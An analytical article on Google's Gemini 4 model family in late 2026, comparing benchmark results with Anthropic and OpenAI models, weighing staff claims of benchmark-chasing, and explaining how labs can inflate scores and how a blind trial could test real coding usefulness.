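| Neon | November 18 | November 18 | $3 / $15 | Complex coding at a lower cost |

Google first gave Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌终于推出旗舰AI模型 但实战性能却遭员工质疑* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg's sources confirmed that Google had abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro. 鲍's *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, a second summary, adds that Gemini 4 is very large and probably expensive to run, which fits what Pichai had said about base models. It also cites an analyst's estimate that a single training run for a leading model can cost up to $400 million.

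Carbon followed four weeks after Argon. The announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), called it "our strongest model" and highlighted its "long horizon capabilities". Google had set up the strike team to fix its models' weakness in this area. According to *Two Hours of Carbon* (paddo, 2026), Google's model card describes Carbon as "based on Gemini 4 Argon". Four weeks is too short for a new pretraining run of that size, so most of the difference between the two models probably comes from later training, as seems to have happened with the Flash models that summer.

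Google also released Carbon first to selected defenders against cyberattacks, and everyone else waited nearly two weeks. The delay reduced the benefit of Carbon's lead on Artificial Analysis's general index. Carbon ranked first when Google announced it, but Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, one day before Carbon's general release, and Fable took the lead (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, VentureBeat).

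Google then introduced two cheaper models. *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) describes Hydrogen as the workhorse below Argon and Carbon, suited to quick, repeated work on existing code. Six days later, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Neon, which costs less than Carbon and scores slightly higher. Once Carbon's discount ended on November 30, most programmers had little reason to choose Carbon over Neon.

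### Google's own comparisons

Google published a table of results on 19 tests with its launch post for Argon on October 13. Argon came first outright on 13, tied on one and trailed on five, according to a count in The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), from an automated news site. Google itself had run Argon on ten of the tests. The site found an outside check for only one headline claim, that Argon led an index by Vals AI. The index confirmed a lead of 1.9 points, but over a model that Google had left out of its table.

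Carbon's table was even more favorable. ClawBeat's *Google’s Gemini 4 Carbon tops the charts (for now)* (2026), an automated summary of the newsletter The Rundown, reports that Carbon came first on 15 of 17 tests. Its biggest leads over OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were in reasoning about long inputs, hacking, automating office workflows and mathematics. Software engineering was not on that list, and Google's own figures for two demanding coding tests show why:

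| Test in Google's table | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (varied work at the command line) | 65.2% | 59.6% | 59.1% |
| FrontierSWE 2 (projects of up to 20 hours) | 61.2% | 62.3% | 65.5% |

Google probably did not run the first test itself. *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, which presents Artificial Analysis's own runs, lists the same 65.2% for Carbon, and Google's table also included Carbon's score on Artificial Analysis's general index. It is reassuring that an independent tester got this number.

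Carbon led Opus 5.5 by 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench, or fewer than four of the 66 tasks. On FrontierSWE, which gives partial credit on each of 34 projects, Carbon trailed Opus by less than half the credit for one project and Astra by the credit for about one and a half. Neither test reliably separates the three models. Still, Carbon did not lead on FrontierSWE, whose longer tasks are closer to the strike team's original goal.

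### What independent testers found

The best independent evidence is Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which combines several coding tests. It runs each model in its developer's own harness, so it compares complete products, as programmers do. Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that Carbon in Google's Antigravity CLI scored 59 in late October, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, at 62. Artificial Analysis also said that Google had "historically underperformed in this area".

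Carbon ranked second on two of the tests in that index, with 64% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 51% on FrontierCode, where Opus 5.5 scored 56%. Opus probably led on Terminal-Bench too. If so, it scored higher there in Claude Code than its 59.6% in Google's table, and Anthropic still had the better harness.

Even so, Google's models had improved a great deal since September. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Gemini 3.8 Flash had solved about 13 of the 66 tasks, and Carbon solved about 42. The harness may account for a small part of that gain, and Carbon is a much bigger and more expensive model. But the Flash releases had improved mainly on software repairs rather than on the wider range of work this test covers, so Carbon's result supports Pichai's argument that Google needed a larger base model. Nobody outside Google can yet separate the effect of the base model from that of the training that followed.

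Carbon also makes things up less often. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 11% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 50% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88% a year earlier, on an older version of the test.

In November, both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives these results for coding agents on November 18:

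| Model and harness | Effort setting | Coding Agent Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon in Antigravity CLI | Extra high | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code | Extra high | 58 | $15.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | Maximum | 58 | $12.61 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon in Antigravity CLI | High | 55 | not given |

Opus 5.5 and Carbon had each lost four points in three weeks. Models don't get worse that fast, so the index must have changed. Artificial Analysis gave no reason, but it had moved its coding comparison to Terminal-Bench 4.1, which uses the same 66 tasks with revised graders. It also now lists a second version of FrontierCode. The October and November scores are therefore not comparable, though Opus and Carbon remained three points apart.

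Neon's one-point lead over the two Claude models is best read as a tie. Fable might also have scored higher at its maximum setting, which Artificial Analysis used for the general index. Neon was much cheaper, however, as Opus cost almost twice as much per task and Fable more than twice as much.

OpenAI's newest model also scored about the same as Google's in Artificial Analysis's own runs of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came first with 67.2%, followed by Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The gap between first and third place is about two tasks.

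### Two scores on the general index

Google is further behind on the general index, where Carbon scored 59 in October and Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November. The two scores come from nearly the same test. Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index on October 27, one day before Carbon's result and two weeks before Fable came out, and has since made small revisions, up to version 5.0.2. By November 18, Carbon's score had risen to 60, and Neon had 61, in third place behind Fable and GPT-6.2 Astra.

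On a fair comparison, Fable was therefore four points ahead of Google's best model in November, not six. Google's position had been nearly the opposite a year earlier, when Gemini 3 Pro led the general index but at best tied on repairs to real projects.

### The complaint about Argon

On September 30, the day Google announced Argon, Bloomberg reported that some employees with access to it were disappointed. People with direct knowledge of the work said that it did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it for their jobs, and that it had trouble with some coding tasks. 凤凰网 and 鲍 give similar accounts. One of the people said that Argon was weak at front-end design, which determines how an app or website looks and responds. Two people thought that Google had been "benchmaxxing", the industry's word for chasing test scores while neglecting usefulness.

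Google called the claims about coding inaccurate and stood by the model (Schoon, 2026, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*). Google referred Bloomberg to remarks Kavukcuoglu had made a week earlier at a conference held by The Information, where he expressed full confidence in his team and said Google was certainly at the frontier. These general remarks predated Bloomberg's story and didn't answer the specific complaint about front-end work.

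A Google employee familiar with the model's development said that Google had tested Gemini 4 rigorously, denied that it did badly on messy, real coding tasks, and described a broad consensus inside the company that it was a frontier model. Bloomberg's other sources were divided. Some employees thought that Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra were improving faster than Gemini, while others thought that Google had caught up.

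Later measurements partly support the complaint about design. In AA-Briefcase, a private test by Artificial Analysis, agents produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Carbon scored 293 Elo points higher than Argon on presentation quality, a very large gain, and Neon took first place on that measure three weeks later. Websites, like slides, depend on layout and visual judgment, so Argon probably did have a weakness that Google then fixed quickly. The Information had reported in the summer that the strike team's wider task included presentations.

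The evidence on benchmaxxing is less direct. Argon led 13 of the 19 tests that Google chose in October. But it scored only 50 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, the first version to draw mostly on private data. That was nine points below Carbon, a model built on Argon. These results are what one would expect if Argon's strengths lay in public tests, but also if Google had simply picked the tests that Argon was good at, a lesser and very common fault.

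### How scores can rise without the work getting better

A lab can raise its benchmark scores in several ways that do little for users, and most of them don't involve cheating.

The crudest way to inflate a benchmark score is to let the test's answers into the training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because people had published solutions to them, but the remaining tasks are public too.

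A lab can also train on new tasks that closely resemble the test. Suppose that repairs to existing code make up 30% of a programmer's work and 100% of a benchmark, and that a model succeeds half the time on every kind of task. Training on thousands of similar repairs raises its success rate on them to 80%. The benchmark score rises by 30 points, but the share of the programmer's work that the model can do rises by only 9 points, from 50% to 59%.

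Automatic grading also distorts training by teaching the model only what the grader can measure. Tests can check whether a button works but can't easily check whether it is ugly. A model might therefore improve for months on graded tasks while its front-end design stayed poor, as Bloomberg's source described.

A lab usually makes many versions of a model and releases the one that looks best, which inflates its benchmark score even if nobody trains for the test. Suppose a lab has 20 versions that would each solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks on average, and luck typically moves a single result by two points. The highest of the 20 results will average about 63.7%. If the lab announces that score, 3.7 points of it come from luck, which is more than the gap between first and third place on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

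Customers encourage this by comparing models on their scores. Edwin Chen, founder of the data company Surge AI, told Bloomberg that it was like boasting about a child's SAT results, which don't carry over to real-world performance. Chen has an interest here, since Surge makes its own benchmark, but his comparison is fair.

### A test that would settle it

The easiest way to check whether a model's training favored a public benchmark is to write new tasks of the same kind, keep them secret, and run every model on both sets. Because the new tasks may be harder, a drop in one model's score is evidence only if it is larger than its rivals' drops. If Gemini dropped from 65% to 50% and Claude from 60% to 55%, Gemini's extra ten-point drop would be strong evidence that its training had favored the public set.

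FrontierCode comes fairly close to this. Its tasks are private, and agents are graded on whether a project's maintainers would accept their changes. Carbon ranked second on FrontierCode in October and second on the public Terminal-Bench. It also led a general index built mostly from private data. If Google had tuned Carbon heavily to public tests, the model should have done worse on the private ones, so the charge doesn't seem to fit Carbon, though it could still apply to Argon.

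A twin benchmark still uses tasks that somebody has tidied up for a test. To find out how models do at real work, a company would have to let programmers bring their own tasks, assign each task at random to one of two models in the same harness, and hide from the programmers which model did it. Reviewers who also didn't know would decide whether to accept the code, and the company would measure how much of it remained in use a few months later. If reviewers accepted 60% of one model's work and 65% of the other's, the company would need about 1,500 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level.

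Google could easily collect that many, as its trial of Gemini for Google showed. A trial against Claude would probably have to use open-source projects, so that Google's private code isn't exposed to a competitor. Without such a trial, employees' opinions are hard to interpret. By late October, Google staff reportedly rated Carbon equal to Opus 5.5 in coding. Artificial Analysis's results make this plausible, but most of Google's engineers couldn't use Claude Code at work.

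### Programmers' own trials

Outside programmers with private code can run a small version of the test. Paddo, a developer and blogger, gives each model 20 runs at fixing problems in a production codebase that no lab has seen. Carbon completed 17 cleanly, the best result so far on this test, and Argon had completed 16 a month earlier. That difference is too small to rank the two models, but Argon's score is evidence against the claim that it fails on messy, real code, at least for this codebase.

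Neon also got good reviews. In *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model*, Copes (2026) first gave it two small jobs, rewriting a commit message and searching through 100,000 tokens of text. Neon got every answer right but used a lot of tokens thinking about the short tasks. Copes then collected results from people who had tested it on harder work, including a developer who used it on real repositories to find out why a server was slow and to make a program smaller and faster. Copes concluded that the highest effort setting is rarely worth its extra cost, and noted that the model still fell short in some places.

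Both reviewers noticed how much text the Gemini 4 models produce. Carbon used more tokens than any other model paddo had tested and took about 30 minutes per fix. Google acknowledges in its launch post for Carbon that the model uses more tokens than Argon to explore a problem thoroughly. On Artificial Analysis's general index, though, the two cost almost the same per task at full price ($7.76 for Carbon and $7.68 for Argon), so higher spending doesn't explain Carbon's nine-point gain.

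Google's pricing suits long jobs in one respect, which is that it charges 95% less for the history an agent rereads at every turn, if the system has stored it. For a 100-turn job in which the model reads 10 million tokens, the discount cuts the reading cost at Neon's prices from about $30 to about $2.

None of this shows how many programmers have switched to Gemini. Google told Bloomberg in September that use of its business version of Gemini, its chatbot app and its search engine's AI mode was growing, and that the app and AI mode had passed a billion users in total. Most of the people in those figures don't write code. According to Franzen, Google has begun to preview a feature in Antigravity that lets a team of agents divide up a project and check one another's work. This might attract programmers who already use Claude Code for such jobs.

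It would also use up a subscription quickly. The morning after Carbon's general release, paddo started four sessions at once on Google's $99.99 monthly plan, at medium effort. All four stopped just over two hours later because the account had reached its quota. Thirteen runs had finished, and four were cut off partway through a fix. Someone running one session at a time could probably have lasted most of a working day.
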